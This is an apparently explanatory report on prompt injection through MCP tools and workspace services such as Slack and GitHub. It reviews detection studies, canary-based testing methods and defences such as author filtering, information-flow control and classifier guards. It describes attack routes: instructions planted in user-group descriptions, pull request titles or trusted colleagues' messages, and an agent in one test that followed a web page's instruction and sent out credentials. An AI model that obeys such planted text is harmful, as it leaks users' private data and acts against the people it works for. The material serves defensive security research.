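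MCPSEC's fidelity ratings still help a team decide what to check first. The researchers ran the tools, and among those that passed on any outside data, MCPSEC had given low ratings to 88.0% of the tools with implausible scenarios and 27.1% of those with plausible ones. Starting with the high ratings would save effort, but ignoring the low ones would discard more than a quarter of the plausible scenarios.

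Some of the paper's authors did all the labelling, which could have favoured their own system. They rated the tools on the four criteria without seeing MCPSEC's ratings, which reduces that risk. But when they tested which tools were vulnerable, they reused inputs from their earlier runtime measurements, which covered only the tools that MCPSEC had flagged. They knew those tools better than the other 34, so vulnerabilities in them may have been easier to confirm. That would make MCPSEC's recall look higher than it is.

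### A study in which simple labelling appears to work

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, obtained much better figures from a simpler method. They gave a language model the tool descriptions from 1,360 MCP servers, one server at a time, and asked which of the 12,230 tools could fetch outside text, read private data or send data out. (Their system, MCP-SEC, is unrelated to MCPSEC.) For tools that fetch outside text, they report 99.2% recall and 86.5% precision (the share of flagged tools that belonged in the category).

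These figures depend on the labels of three reviewers, who judged each tool after reading the model's summary, reasoning and verdict, with the original description for reference. If the model argued convincingly that a harmful tool was harmless, the reviewers could easily agree and count its mistake as a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues based their 95 labels on tests of the tools themselves, so their lower recall for direct prompting is the more credible estimate.

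The categories also show how a model might overlook a workspace channel. Zhao and colleagues give reading chat history and email as examples of access to private data. A Slack channel is private data to its reader, but it is also full of text that other people wrote. A tool can belong to both categories in their scheme, but only 11 of the 1,062 tools they confirmed by running them did. In their attack tests, a Gmail tool brings in the attacker's text and a Slack history tool supplies the private data, although either tool could do both.

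The researchers confirmed a tool that fetches outside text in only 3 of 54 communication and email servers, compared with 10 of 36 social media servers. Limited access may explain some of this difference, because about 30% of all the servers needed accounts or tokens that the researchers couldn't easily get. The model had flagged 5,666 tools before these tests, and limited access also means that the unconfirmed ones weren't necessarily false alarms.

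### What happens to a field the model forgets

Work on agents that operate a computer through its screen is a closer comparison, because a page on GitHub or Reddit also mixes the site's own text with text from its users. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) tests whether a language model can find the users' text from the page's structure alone, with the words removed so that they can't influence the model. The model writes rules that pick out untrusted regions, such as comments and reviews. If the rules miss a region, its content remains visible to the agent.

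The system in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) instead hides the whole screen by default and has a model propose rules for what to reveal. A program counts the elements each rule covers, and the model deletes rules that are too broad. A later check on the real text can withdraw trust but never add it. If the model forgets a region, that region stays hidden, which may stop the agent from doing its job but doesn't expose the agent to an attacker.

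When Qwen3.8-27B did the labelling, the earlier method missed 44.1% of the untrusted free text and the new one missed none. The researchers were comparing their own system with a competitor, and screens differ from tool lists, but the result supports the idea behind MCPSEC of dividing the material into parts and deciding in advance which kind of mistake to avoid.

Seip and colleagues treat a region as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can cause it to display something different. This is a better test than who wrote the text, because it covers a comment that a colleague wrote but a stranger could edit. It also covers issue counts and commit identifiers, which can't carry an instruction. They include these anyway because people and models can apply the rule consistently, whereas judging whether a particular field could hold an attack is harder.

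A wrong label can do more damage if a defence relies on it. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a language model labels each tool's output as trusted or unfiltered, and people then correct the labels. One rule blocks sensitive actions that follow from unfiltered outside content. If the model labelled a merge tool's output as trusted and the reviewers missed the mistake, that rule would not block a sensitive action prompted by an instruction in a pull request title, and the system allows anything that no rule matches. The system blocked every attack in two benchmarks, but those tests assumed correct labels.

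### Tracing with more access

A team that has the code can trace where text goes instead of asking a model to guess. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, studied 1,033 GitHub actions that use AI and recorded which of their inputs become part of an agent's prompt. They then built a program that traces issue bodies, pull request descriptions and comments through a workflow's code to those inputs, and from there to any sensitive step that uses the agent's output. They report 343 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Because the program follows each value through the code, it doesn't assume an action is safe just because it looks familiar.

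A team with a working agent but no code for its servers can test the agent instead. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists an agent's tools, sends it ordinary requests such as checking unread email, and examines what the agent retrieves and does. The system adjusts later requests according to the results, and when it finds an injected instruction, it temporarily blocks that route so that the search moves on to others. This shows how a particular agent behaves, which metadata can't. But the system searches for instructions already present in the connected sources, so it could miss an open channel that no attacker has used yet.

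## What do permissions and paid plans leave untested?

A team that runs a tool can see exactly what it returns, which the tool's description often leaves out. But many workspace tools work only with a paid subscription, a token with the right permissions or an administrator's account. A tester without the required access gets an error message and doesn't learn what the tool returns to users who have it.

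### A Slack tool that is hard to test

In Slack, a user group lets people notify several colleagues at once, for example by writing `@designers`. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who puts an instruction in a group's description and waits for another user to change the group's name. When that user's agent makes the change, the tool may return the group's whole record, including the description. MCPSEC proposed this attack from the tool's metadata alone, and the source code supported it.

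The source doesn't report a live test. It explains that one would need a paid workspace, a token with the `usergroups:write` scope and a role that allows managing user groups. If any of these is missing, the tester gets no successful result to examine.

This matches Slack's current documentation. According to Slack's *Create a user group*, the feature is available on paid subscriptions, and only workspace owners and administrators can create and edit groups unless they extend this right to all members. Slack's *usergroups.update method* page lists a `permission_denied` error for callers whose workspace settings don't allow them to manage groups. The scope appears in Glama's *Slack MCP Server*, a copy of the server's instructions.

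In the copy of the code on Glama, the tool sends Slack only the fields the user wants to change. It then passes on the name, handle and description from Slack's reply, whether or not the user changed them.

The server in this example is a community project. Slack lists no user group tools for its official MCP server, so a team that uses the official server doesn't have this particular problem.

Besides the update tool, the community server has a tool that can give an agent every group's description, and it needs only the `usergroups:read` scope. An ordinary member of a paid workspace could probably use it to check whether the description field carries text, without being able to edit anything.

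### Does the test really need a paid plan?

Zhang and colleagues also tabulated whether each of the 20 servers in their study requires a paid plan to test all the sampled tools. They answered "yes" for Brave Search, Tavily, Browserbase, Google Workspace and Supabase. They answered "no" for Slack, which appears to contradict their example.

The researchers sampled ten of the Slack server's 12 tools, so the two statements would be consistent if the update tool was one of the two left out. But they present that tool as a case from their evaluation, which covered only sampled tools. The copy of the server on Glama, which seems to be a slightly different version, has five tools for user groups. If the tested version had the same five, the sample must have included at least three of them, and none of the five is much use in a workspace without user groups.

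Alternatively, "test" may have meant only calling the tool, even if the call failed. The researchers give a runtime result for all 143 tools that MCPSEC flagged, but they don't explain how they ran tools that needed access they may not have had. They mention error responses among the outputs of tools that passed on no outside content, so a refused call may have been counted in that group.

The simplest explanation is that the entry for Slack is wrong. That error wouldn't change the number of tools confirmed as vulnerable, but it would make the table a poor guide to what a free account can test. The entries for GitHub (41 tools), Notion (22) and Atlassian (73) are also "no", and each covers only ten of the service's tools. They also leave out the role a tester would need. A team that uses one of these services should check each tool against the vendor's current documentation.

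A tester could probably meet both the plan and the role requirement for the Slack tool without paying. Slack's *Developer sandboxes* describes free test organisations with the features of its Enterprise plans, though it doesn't mention user groups by name. Anyone who joins Slack's developer programme can create a basic sandbox without a paid plan or a payment method, and becomes its administrator and owner. Zhang and colleagues may therefore be too pessimistic in concluding that, for tools like this one, a prediction from metadata may be the strongest result an independent analyst can get.

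A basic Slack sandbox doesn't support guest accounts, so a tester can't use one to check what a guest could do. If the tester adds a payment method, which Slack doesn't charge, the sandbox can have up to eight users and two guests. An ordinary workspace, by contrast, lacks the features specific to Enterprise plans, according to Salesforce's *Test your app in a staging environment*.

### Four separate limits

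"No access" can refer to four different ways a test falls short. The error codes in this table come from Slack's *usergroups.create* method, which creates user groups.

| Limit | What the tester needs to know | What Slack returns if the limit gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Does the workspace's subscription include this feature? | `paid_teams_only` or `plan_upgrade_required` |
| Token's scope | Does the token permit this action? | `missing_scope` |
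| Tester's role | May this user do this in this workspace? | `permission_denied` |
| Attacker's role | Could the attacker have written in this field? | No error |

The attacker's role is the easiest of these to miss, because the attacker doesn't make the tool call. If a tester writes a group description from an administrator's account and the text appears in the tool's result, the test shows that the description can reach the agent. It doesn't show that a guest or an ordinary member could have written it.

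With Slack's default settings, both the attacker and the victim would have to be owners or administrators, which leaves few possible attackers apart from someone who has stolen an administrator's account. But according to Slack's *Manage user groups from the Admin dashboard*, an Enterprise organisation can set one policy on user groups for all its workspaces. If that policy let every member edit groups, the number of possible attackers could rise from a handful to thousands without any change to the tool or its code.

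The token's scope also affects tools that only read. For the official server's channel-reading tool, Slack lists separate scopes for public channels, private channels, group messages and direct messages. A tester whose token covers only public channels can't test text in the other three.

An agent's access also depends on the type of token. On the community server, an agent with a bot token can't search messages and can read only the channels that someone has invited the bot to. The server can instead run on a user's browser session, with no scopes. A test with a narrow token is therefore weak evidence about the exposure of a colleague who has connected the same server through their browser.

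Free plans can lack ordinary features. *Slack MCP server*, a guide by LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, says the official server's tools for canvases (Slack's shared documents) require a paid plan. Slack's own page on the server doesn't mention this. If LiteLLM is right, a test in a free workspace wouldn't cover canvases, an obvious place for one user's text to reach another user's agent.

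### What one free workspace covers

Suppose the ticket tracker at Mira's company has a free plan and a paid plan, and its tokens are either read-only or read-and-write. The attacker might be a contractor, an employee or an administrator. Three attacker roles, two token scopes and two plans make 12 combinations. A tester with a free workspace and a read-only token can cover three of them.

| Attacker's role | Free plan, read-only | Free plan, read-and-write | Paid plan, read-only | Paid plan, read-and-write |
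|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Employee | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Administrator | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Even these three require a separate attacker account for each role. A tester who writes the text and reads it back from the same account covers one combination at most. The table also assumes that the agent always works for the same kind of user. If it might work for either an employee or an administrator, there are 24 combinations.

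Testing three of the 12 combinations doesn't necessarily cover a quarter of the risk. Some combinations may not exist, for example if the tracker offers contractor accounts only to paying customers, and others may give identical results.

Mira's company doesn't need to test all 12 combinations either. It pays for the tracker and its agents can edit tickets, so it needs the three in the last column. The tester with the free workspace covered none of them. A company can therefore learn very little about its own agents from an independent test, even a careful and accurate one.

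### How many servers are closed to outsiders?

Zhang and colleagues counted 3,007 of 18,770 registry servers (16.0%) that have no public code or package, and 1,210 (6.4%) that require a secret, such as an API key, before a user can set up the connection. They don't report how many servers are in both groups, so the share in at least one is between 16.0% and 22.5%.

Neither figure shows how many servers need a paid plan, since many services give out API keys for free. The 6.4% may also leave out some servers that need an account, because with OAuth a user logs in when they connect and doesn't have to supply a secret beforehand.

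### Why 82 tools went unconfirmed

Zhang and colleagues sampled 177 tools and confirmed 95 as vulnerable. They give five reasons, labelled C1 to C5, why a tool might not be among the 95. The last column is an interpretation of what each reason implies.

| Label | Reason | What it suggests about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The researchers' subscription didn't let them call it | Nothing |
| C2 | A test would have destroyed something, had an irreversible effect or been visible to other people | Nothing |
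| C3 | Its source was structured data rather than text | Lower risk, unless the structure contains text |
| C4 | It didn't return outside content | Probably safe |
| C5 | None of the other reasons applied, but the researchers couldn't prove it was safe | Unclear |

The researchers also excluded tools that relied on permissions their accounts didn't have. None of the five reasons clearly covers this exclusion, because C1 mentions only the subscription.

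The researchers don't report how many of the 82 tools belong to each category, so the total is hard to interpret. They found nearly all the vulnerable tools if most of the 82 returned no outside content, but they could have missed many if most were too expensive or too risky to test.

The 95 tools confirmed as vulnerable make up 53.7% of the sample. That figure is a minimum, because some of the other 82 may also be vulnerable.

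At runtime, 104 of the flagged tools passed on outside text that could still contain an instruction. Only 94 of the 95 confirmed tools had been flagged, so the researchers did not confirm at least ten of those 104. They may have been unable to test these tools safely, or an attacker may not have been able to control the source of the text.

The same results give a rough upper limit on the number of vulnerable tools. Another 39 flagged tools returned only metadata or no outside content. If all 39 are safe, at most 138 of the 177 tools, or 78%, can be vulnerable. This limit could be too low, because a tool that returned an error for lack of a subscription might look like one that returns nothing.

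Both limits apply only to the sample, not to MCP tools in general.

### Do the gaps fall at random?

Administrative and enterprise functions are likely to be over-represented among the untested tools, though nobody can measure this without a breakdown of the 82. C1 excludes features that services sell to businesses, and C2 excludes tools that might delete, merge or publish something the researchers didn't control. Missing permissions also rule out work that services reserve for administrators.

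The untested tools aren't necessarily vulnerable more often than the tested ones, because tools that only carry out an action tend to return little text, and fewer people can write in administrative fields. But a successful attack on one of these tools could do more harm, because the agent may hold an administrator's token.

A Slack user group can have up to 100 default channels, and Slack automatically adds the group's members to them. On the community server, an agent with the `usergroups:write` scope can change both a group's members and its default channels. An attacker who steered such an agent might therefore influence who can read which conversations.

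The server's default settings make this more likely to matter. For safety, its developers turned off the tool for posting messages by default, but they left on the tools for editing user groups. A team could therefore connect an administrator's agent to the server without deciding that the agent should manage groups.

### How to test without publishing an attack

The obvious way to test a field is to write an injected instruction in it and see what happens. On a live service, other people's agents might read the instruction too. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by keeping the hostile text off the service entirely. Their method, with separate accounts added for the attacker and the user, works like this:

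1. The tester sets up a workspace they own, with one account for the attacker and another for the user. Its plan and settings should match the ones that matter in practice.
2. From the attacker's account, the tester puts a canary in the field. A canary is a harmless marker string, such as a meaningless code, that shows whether text from one place arrives at another.
3. Using the user's token, the tester calls the tool with ordinary input and checks whether the canary appears in the result.
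4. If it does, the tester repeats the call on an MCP server running on their own machine. Just after the canary arrives from the service, the server replaces it with the test text. The tester then checks whether that text is still intact in the tool's result.
5. The tester saves the results and removes the canary from the service.

Step 3 shows that the attacker's text can reach the tool's output. Because step 3 uses a harmless code, which no defence has a reason to react to, step 4 is needed to show whether the server has any defence that would recognise and neutralise an instruction.

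Before counting a tool as vulnerable, the researchers also required that an attacker could control the source and that the tool fetched it when called with realistic input.

Some researchers placed canaries in resources they controlled, including issues, messages, page properties and label descriptions, but they don't mention using separate accounts. Separate accounts matter because what an attacker can do depends on their role. In their penetration test of a GitHub assistant, Eykholt and colleagues considered two attackers, a contributor who could only view code and open issues, and an owner who could also change the code. They tested a copy of the assistant in an isolated environment so that their attacks couldn't disrupt the one in use.

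#### What the method doesn't show

The test text never passes through the live service, so the test skips anything the service would do to it. Slack, for example, rejects a user group description that is too long. A short canary might fit where a full instruction wouldn't, and the test would then make the field look more dangerous than it is. A harmless sentence as long as a realistic instruction would be a better canary for such fields.

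Step 4 also requires control over the server's code. A tester can't replace text inside a vendor-hosted server, such as Slack's official one. They can plant a canary and see whether it comes back, but they can't safely find out whether the server would remove an instruction. Testers have the same problem with the 3,007 servers without public code.

The method also doesn't involve an agent, so it can't measure how often a model would follow injected instructions. Zhang and colleagues separately ran a complete attack using a browser tool, a web page on their own machine and made-up credentials. When they asked the agent to summarise the page, it followed an instruction there and sent them the credentials. Isbarov and colleagues' tests in temporary GitHub repositories also included the model's behaviour.

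#### Permission from the vendor

A tester who owns a workspace can consent to attacks on its contents, but not on the service that hosts it. Many vendors state what testing they allow in the rules of their bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. These rules commonly require researchers to use their own accounts and avoid other customers' data.

Whether a vendor will accept prompt injection as a flaw is less predictable. Notion dismissed PromptArmor's report, while GitHub eventually paid for Guan's. A tester should read the vendor's current rules before starting and, if the rules don't cover prompt injection, ask the vendor in writing. Slack says its sandboxes are for development and application testing, but doesn't say on its sandbox page whether this includes security research.

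### What a test report should state

If a report lists only the tools that failed, readers will assume the others passed. The report should therefore give each tool one of three results: the text got through, the team tested the tool and found no path, or the team didn't test it. For untested tools, the report should give the reason, because "our plan doesn't include this feature" and "this tool returns only a number" mean different things.

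Readers also need to know the conditions of the test:

- **The server's version and the date.** LiteLLM warns that Slack can change the names and fields of its official server's tools without notice.
- **The plan, the type of token, its scopes and the user's role.** Readers can compare these with their own setup.
- **The attacker's role and the field they wrote in.** A path that only administrators can use is less urgent than one open to every guest.
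- **How far the test went.** The team may have used only a canary, replaced it with test text inside the server, or run a complete agent. If they ran an agent, the report should name the model and the number of attempts.

For the ticket tracker at Mira's company, an invented summary might look like this:

On 21 September 2026 we tested 8 of the tracker's 11 tools, using the paid plan and an employee's read-and-write token. A canary in a contractor's comment appeared in the results of three tools. Canaries that an employee placed in titles, comments and label descriptions appeared in the results of five, including the same three. We found no path for a canary through the other three tools we tested. We didn't test the three administrative tools, because we had no administrator's token. We didn't run an agent, so we don't know how often one would follow an instruction in these fields.

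## Which defences work when the attacker is a legitimate user?

Some defences against prompt injection keep outsiders' text away from the agent, and others try to recognise hostile text. A hostile colleague weakens both, because their account has permission to write and their text looks like ordinary work. Defences that limit what any text can make the agent do depend less on who wrote it, but they often make the agent less useful.

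### Returning less text

If someone asks an agent how many tickets are open, a tool can return just the number, so the agent doesn't have to read the tickets. This is safe whether the attacker is a contractor, an employee or someone using a stolen account. But it only works for tasks that don't need the text. An agent can't summarise tickets it hasn't read, and having another model summarise them first doesn't solve the problem, because the summary can repeat an injected instruction.

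Developers can also stop an agent from reading important values from free text. For example, Dingeto and Leeney recommend sending a reply to the address the original message came from, rather than to one the agent finds in the body. Nothing a colleague writes in the message can then redirect the reply. The same approach would work for the Salesforce summary described earlier if the system took the account owner's address from a dedicated field that the attacker couldn't edit.

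GitHub lets users choose individual tools on its MCP server. In its example, an agent that only reads files and pull requests can load two tools instead of 27. GitHub presents this mainly as a way to save context space, but leaving out a tool also removes any channel it would have opened. The remaining tools still return other people's text.

The server's default sanitisation removes invisible characters, hidden HTML attributes and text in code blocks that the page doesn't display, but not visible instructions.

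### Filtering by author

GitHub's Lockdown mode limits an agent to text from people with push access, which is permission to change a repository's code. The server returns an error if the agent requests an issue or pull request written by an outsider, and it leaves out outsiders' comments and reviews. Users have to turn the mode on, and it has no effect on private repositories.

The server has to look up each author's permissions, and this check can fail. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test on a public repository with a token that couldn't look up other people's permissions. The server withheld an outsider's issue, but it also withheld one whose author probably had push access. The failure was safe, but it makes the mode impractical for reading other people's projects.

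Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) describes a more worrying flaw in versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 of the server. When several users shared a server, it ran everyone's Lockdown checks with the first user's credentials, so the results could be wrong for the other users.

GitHub says workflows that sort everyone's issues or detect spam can safely turn Lockdown mode off if they have other safety controls. These workflows have to read strangers' text to be useful, so they can't rely on Lockdown mode to filter it out.

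#### Integrity filtering

GitHub's Agentic Workflows have a more detailed filter, which assigns each item a level of trust. GitHub defines four levels that a team can choose as the minimum:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Text from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository |
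| `unapproved` | Text from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| `none` | Everything else, including text from people with no connection to the project |

A gateway between the agent and GitHub removes anything below the minimum before the model sees it. By default, the minimum is `approved` for public repositories, and private repositories have no filter.

The team can make exceptions by listing a contractor as a trusted user or letting a maintainer approve a particular issue with a label. It can also block a user, which overrides everything else.

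Turning on the filter in a private repository does little to stop guests. If Mira's company kept its tickets in a private repository, a minimum of `approved` would let Tomas's comment through, because every item there already counts as approved. Raising the minimum to `merged` would remove his comment, but also Priya's bug report. The team could block Tomas by name or use a label to hide an issue from the agent, but only after someone suspected him.

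The filter also fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledges that the system will still label comments from that account `approved`. The team can block the account once it discovers the theft.

GitHub's two filters also exclude different users, because members and collaborators don't always have push access. The table shows which text each filter would keep out.

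| Who writes the hostile text | Lockdown mode, public repository | Minimum `approved`, public repository | Minimum `approved`, private repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Kept out | Kept out | Can't write there |
| Member or collaborator without push access | Kept out | Gets through | Gets through |
| Employee with push access | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |
| Thief with a maintainer's account | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |

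Approving individual items is also risky. A maintainer who merges an outsider's pull request has presumably checked the code but may not have read every sentence of the description, and the merged pull request then has the highest level of trust. Approval labels are risky if a triage agent can add them, because a stranger who controls that agent could use it to get an issue past another agent's filter.

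### Limiting what the agent can do

Suppose Mira's company takes customers' bug reports in a public repository and keeps its product's code in a private one. It wants an agent to read each report, look for the cause in the code and post a reply. The agent would read strangers' text, have access to private data and be able to post in public, the combination that GitLost exploited.

Filtering out everything except colleagues' text would make this agent useless, because customers write the reports. Microsoft advises designers to assume that an injected instruction can make an agent do anything a user's request could. The company deploying the agent therefore has to decide which actions it should be unable to take, regardless of who requests them.

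#### Narrow tokens and separate sessions

A token that covers only these two repositories protects the company's other code from both strangers and colleagues. According to GitHub (2026), how its server applies the limit depends on the type of token. With an older "classic" token, the server hides tools outside the token's scope. With a newer fine-grained token, the agent sees every tool, but GitHub refuses any action outside the token's permissions. With an OAuth login, the server can ask the user for more access when a tool needs it.

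Requests for more access can gradually undo a limit on what the agent can reach. Defra's *Official Technical Assessment*, a British government review of GitHub's MCP server, warns of "scope creep", in which users grant access out of habit.

A narrow token can't protect the code that the agent needs for its job. Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session would protect it, but would also stop the agent from comparing a report with the code. The company could split the work instead:

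1. An agent with access only to the public repository reads the report. It fills in a form with the product's version number and the affected component, which it chooses from a fixed list.
2. Ordinary code checks the form and rejects anything else.
3. An agent in a new session receives the form and reads the private code. It saves its findings where only the developers can see them.
4. A developer reads the findings and writes the public reply.

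A hostile customer could still make the first agent choose the wrong component, which would waste some time. But the second agent never reads the customer's words and can't post in public. A hostile employee could mislead the second agent by putting an instruction in the private code, but couldn't make it publish anything. The drawbacks are that the second agent doesn't see details that don't fit the form, and a developer has to write each reply.

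#### No public posting after private reading

A more flexible rule would let one agent read both repositories but stop it from posting publicly once it had read private code. This would apply whether the instruction to publish came from a stranger, an employee or the user.

To enforce such a rule, software has to track each piece of data through the task, a technique called information-flow control. When data enters the context, the system labels it with how trustworthy it is and who may read it. The system also labels anything the agent derives from that data, and checks the labels before the agent writes anywhere.

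In Microsoft's description, the confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. This matters among colleagues because an agent can leak a document inside the company by copying it to a folder that too many people can open. If the agent combined a document that Mira and Priya may read with one that Priya and Tomas may read, a cautious system would let only Priya see the result. If the documents were just labelled "internal", all three could see it.

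GitHub has built part of this. Its MCP server can attach labels to tool results, and a separate service enforces them, according to documentation on pkg.go.dev. GitHub Next says Agentic Workflows already track private data but don't yet stop it from reaching the wrong place, so integrity filtering can't prevent leaks from one repository to another.

#### Controls on output

Agentic Workflows restrict what an agent can change. The agent has read-only access and must declare any change it proposes. A separate process with its own permissions then makes the change, as GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes. According to GitHub's *Example*, the system blocks any type of change that the team didn't list in advance.

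These controls work the same way for every author, but in GitLost the data leaked through a comment that the workflow was allowed to post. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes another layer, an isolated container behind a firewall, but that doesn't stop a permitted comment either.

GitHub's hosted MCP server also checks what agents send to public repositories. GitHub (2025) says the server scans the input of every tool call and blocks the call if it finds an exposed secret, such as an access key. Most users can override the block. The scan can stop a credential from leaking, whoever asked for it, but it isn't designed to recognise a salary or a confidential plan.

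#### Confirmation before writes

The company could also ask the user to confirm every change. This can stop an attack by a colleague if the confirmation shows exactly what the agent will send and who will receive it. Showing where the text came from is less reliable, because a familiar name may wrongly reassure the user.

People also start approving confirmation requests without reading them when the requests are frequent. An agent that posts forty replies a day would need forty careful decisions, so confirmation is more useful for rare actions, such as publishing something the agent derived from private code.

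### Tracking where text came from

In the split design, developers had to decide in advance which details could pass from one agent to the other. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, describe a system that makes a similar separation during the task:

1. The main model receives the user's request and can use every tool.
2. When a tool returns text from an untrusted source, the system stores the text and shows the main model only an identifier, such as `#DATA0`.
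3. If the main model needs something from the text, such as a date, it asks a second model to extract it. The second model can read the text but has few or no tools, and it doesn't see the rest of the user's data.
4. The system replaces the second model's answer with another identifier, because hostile text may have influenced it.
5. The main model can use an identifier in a tool call, and the system then inserts the real text. If the action needs more access than the second model has, the system asks the user first.

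If Tomas's comment contained an instruction, the main model would receive only an identifier. If Mira asked the agent to follow that instruction, the system would show her the text and a question about whether she trusted it.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, changing some so that the agent had to use untrusted data. They included attacks that gave instructions and attacks that only supplied false or malicious information. The first two columns show how many tasks the agents completed, and the last two show how many tasks at least one attack affected.

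| Model | Completed, no defence | Completed, with defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 62% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 48% | 64% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 65% | 39% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% | 47% | 47% | 0% |

The defence stopped the attacks but reduced the completion rate by 15 to 20 percentage points. About three-quarters of the lost tasks failed because the main model mishandled the untrusted data, for example by using an identifier incorrectly. The models date from 2024, so newer ones might lose fewer tasks. Tasks also took 63% longer and cost 88% more.

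The zeros also depend on the user's decisions. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the system raised an alert, because the user could then refuse the action. The system raised an average of 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked before every tool call. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may not know enough to decide, or may approve out of convenience.

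#### What a trusted colleague could do

The system treats every tool result as untrusted by default, but for the tests Kim and colleagues used a policy that listed certain sources as trusted, partly so that the tasks would include both trusted and untrusted data. The right-hand column is an interpretation of who could exploit each entry.

| Source listed as trusted | Who might get hostile text through |
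|---|---|
| Direct messages from three named Slack members | Any of the three, or a thief with one of their accounts |
| Private Slack channels | Anyone who can post there, including a guest |
| Private documents | The author of any text the user pasted in, and anyone else who can edit the document |
| Email from any address at the company | Any employee, or a thief with an employee's account |

Suppose Bob, one of the three Slack members, sends the user a message containing an instruction. Because Bob is on the list, the main model receives the full text and can use every tool. The system didn't replace the message with an identifier, so it has nothing to track and raises no alert if the model obeys. Bob could try to make the agent send him a private file or change someone's calendar, and the model's training would be the only defence.

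The entry for private channels is even broader, because the system labels messages there by channel, not by sender. A contractor in the channel therefore gets the same trust as the manager who created it. Kim and colleagues say they assumed that such a channel was well managed and that only trusted users could write in it.

The results don't show how the system would perform against Bob, because the study assumed an outside attacker. A team could protect itself by removing colleagues from the trusted list, but it would get more alerts. The system raises one whenever untrusted text appears in the agent's final answer, so even a summary of colleagues' tickets would require approval. The average of 1.5 alerts per task came from tests in which many colleagues were trusted, and the study doesn't report the average without that trust.

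#### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system in which the main model writes a short program for the user's whole request before it sees any outside text. As the program runs, a second model, which can't call tools, extracts values from documents and messages. The system records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call.

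A hostile colleague can't add a step to the program, because the main model wrote it without reading their text. They can still supply a false value, such as a wrong address, and the policy determines whether a value from that source may go into an email. If the policy allows any value written by a colleague, it will allow the wrong address.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. It does poorly when a task's steps depend on what someone else wrote. For example, if Mira asks her agent to "address the review comments", the main model can't write the program without reading the comments.

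#### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that individual users can't override. SEAgent, the system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, applies this approach to agents. It labels tools and tracks the path of calls between agents, tools and databases. Depending on its rules, it can allow an action, block it or ask the user.

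Because the label is attached to the tool, it is the same for every author. If a team labelled its Slack tool as a source of untrusted text, the same rules would apply to an instruction from a manager as to one from a guest. That would help against a stolen account, but could also interfere with ordinary requests from colleagues.

SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps applications apart, completed up to 34% fewer. But SEAgent's task-completion results come from different benchmarks from the ones in which it blocked every attack, so they don't show how much useful work it would stop in a workspace where most of the text comes from other people.

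### Detecting injected text

A detector, often called a guard, checks each tool result before the agent reads it and blocks anything that looks like an attack. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so a trusted account gives the attacker no automatic advantage. But the detector has to distinguish hostile instructions from legitimate ones by their wording, and a colleague knows how real instructions in that workplace sound and could imitate them.

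Dingeto and Leeney built a guard called AgentRedGuard along with their AgentRedBench tests. They work for StackOne, which sells integrations, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The guard is a small classifier that scores each tool result for how likely it is to contain an attack, which takes about 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

They tested it on 133 attacks from four services, including Slack, that they had left out of its training. It detected 99.2% of the attacks and didn't flag any of 110 harmless results. Of four openly available guards tested on the same attacks, the best, from ProtectAI, detected 9.8% and wrongly flagged 13.6% of the harmless results. None of the other three detected more than 1.5%. Their developers hadn't trained any of the four on attacks in tool results, so the comparison shows only that they don't suit this job.

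Dingeto and Leeney also ran agents with and without the guard, using only scenarios in which an attack had worked at least once on that model.

| Model | Scenarios | Attacks that succeeded without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 163 | 87.1% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 154 | 85.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 174 | 87.9% | 10.9% |

These are reductions of 75 to 77 percentage points. For Haiku, the number of successful attacks fell from about 142 to 18.

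The guard had an advantage in these tests because Dingeto and Leeney trained it on 660 attacks from runs of their own benchmark. Claude models wrote both those attacks and the 133 in the detection test, so the guard may partly have learned how those models write. Its detection rate fell to 85.5% when GPT-5.4 mini wrote the attacks and to 90.0% when Gemini 3 Flash did. It also fell to between 82% and 89% for types of attack left out of training. These are still good results, but every attack came from the same benchmark.

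The harmless results may also have been too easy to classify. Dingeto and Leeney took the 110 examples from runs without added footers, but real workspaces contain many official-looking notes about where to send a report or who to copy in. A guard that has learned to associate such notes with attacks could block genuine instructions.

Even rare false alarms would matter on a large service. In a separate set of 404 artificial harmless results, the guard flagged one, or about 0.2%. Nakibly and Babo found a single hidden attack in roughly 3.3 million GitHub items. A guard that read that many items would raise about 8,200 false alarms at the same rate. Attacks are more common in some well-known projects, but a team there would still need people to deal with the false alarms.

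#### When the attacker adapts

The tests with agents replayed the same attacks with the guard switched on. A real attacker could change the text after the guard blocked it, but the tests did not include this.

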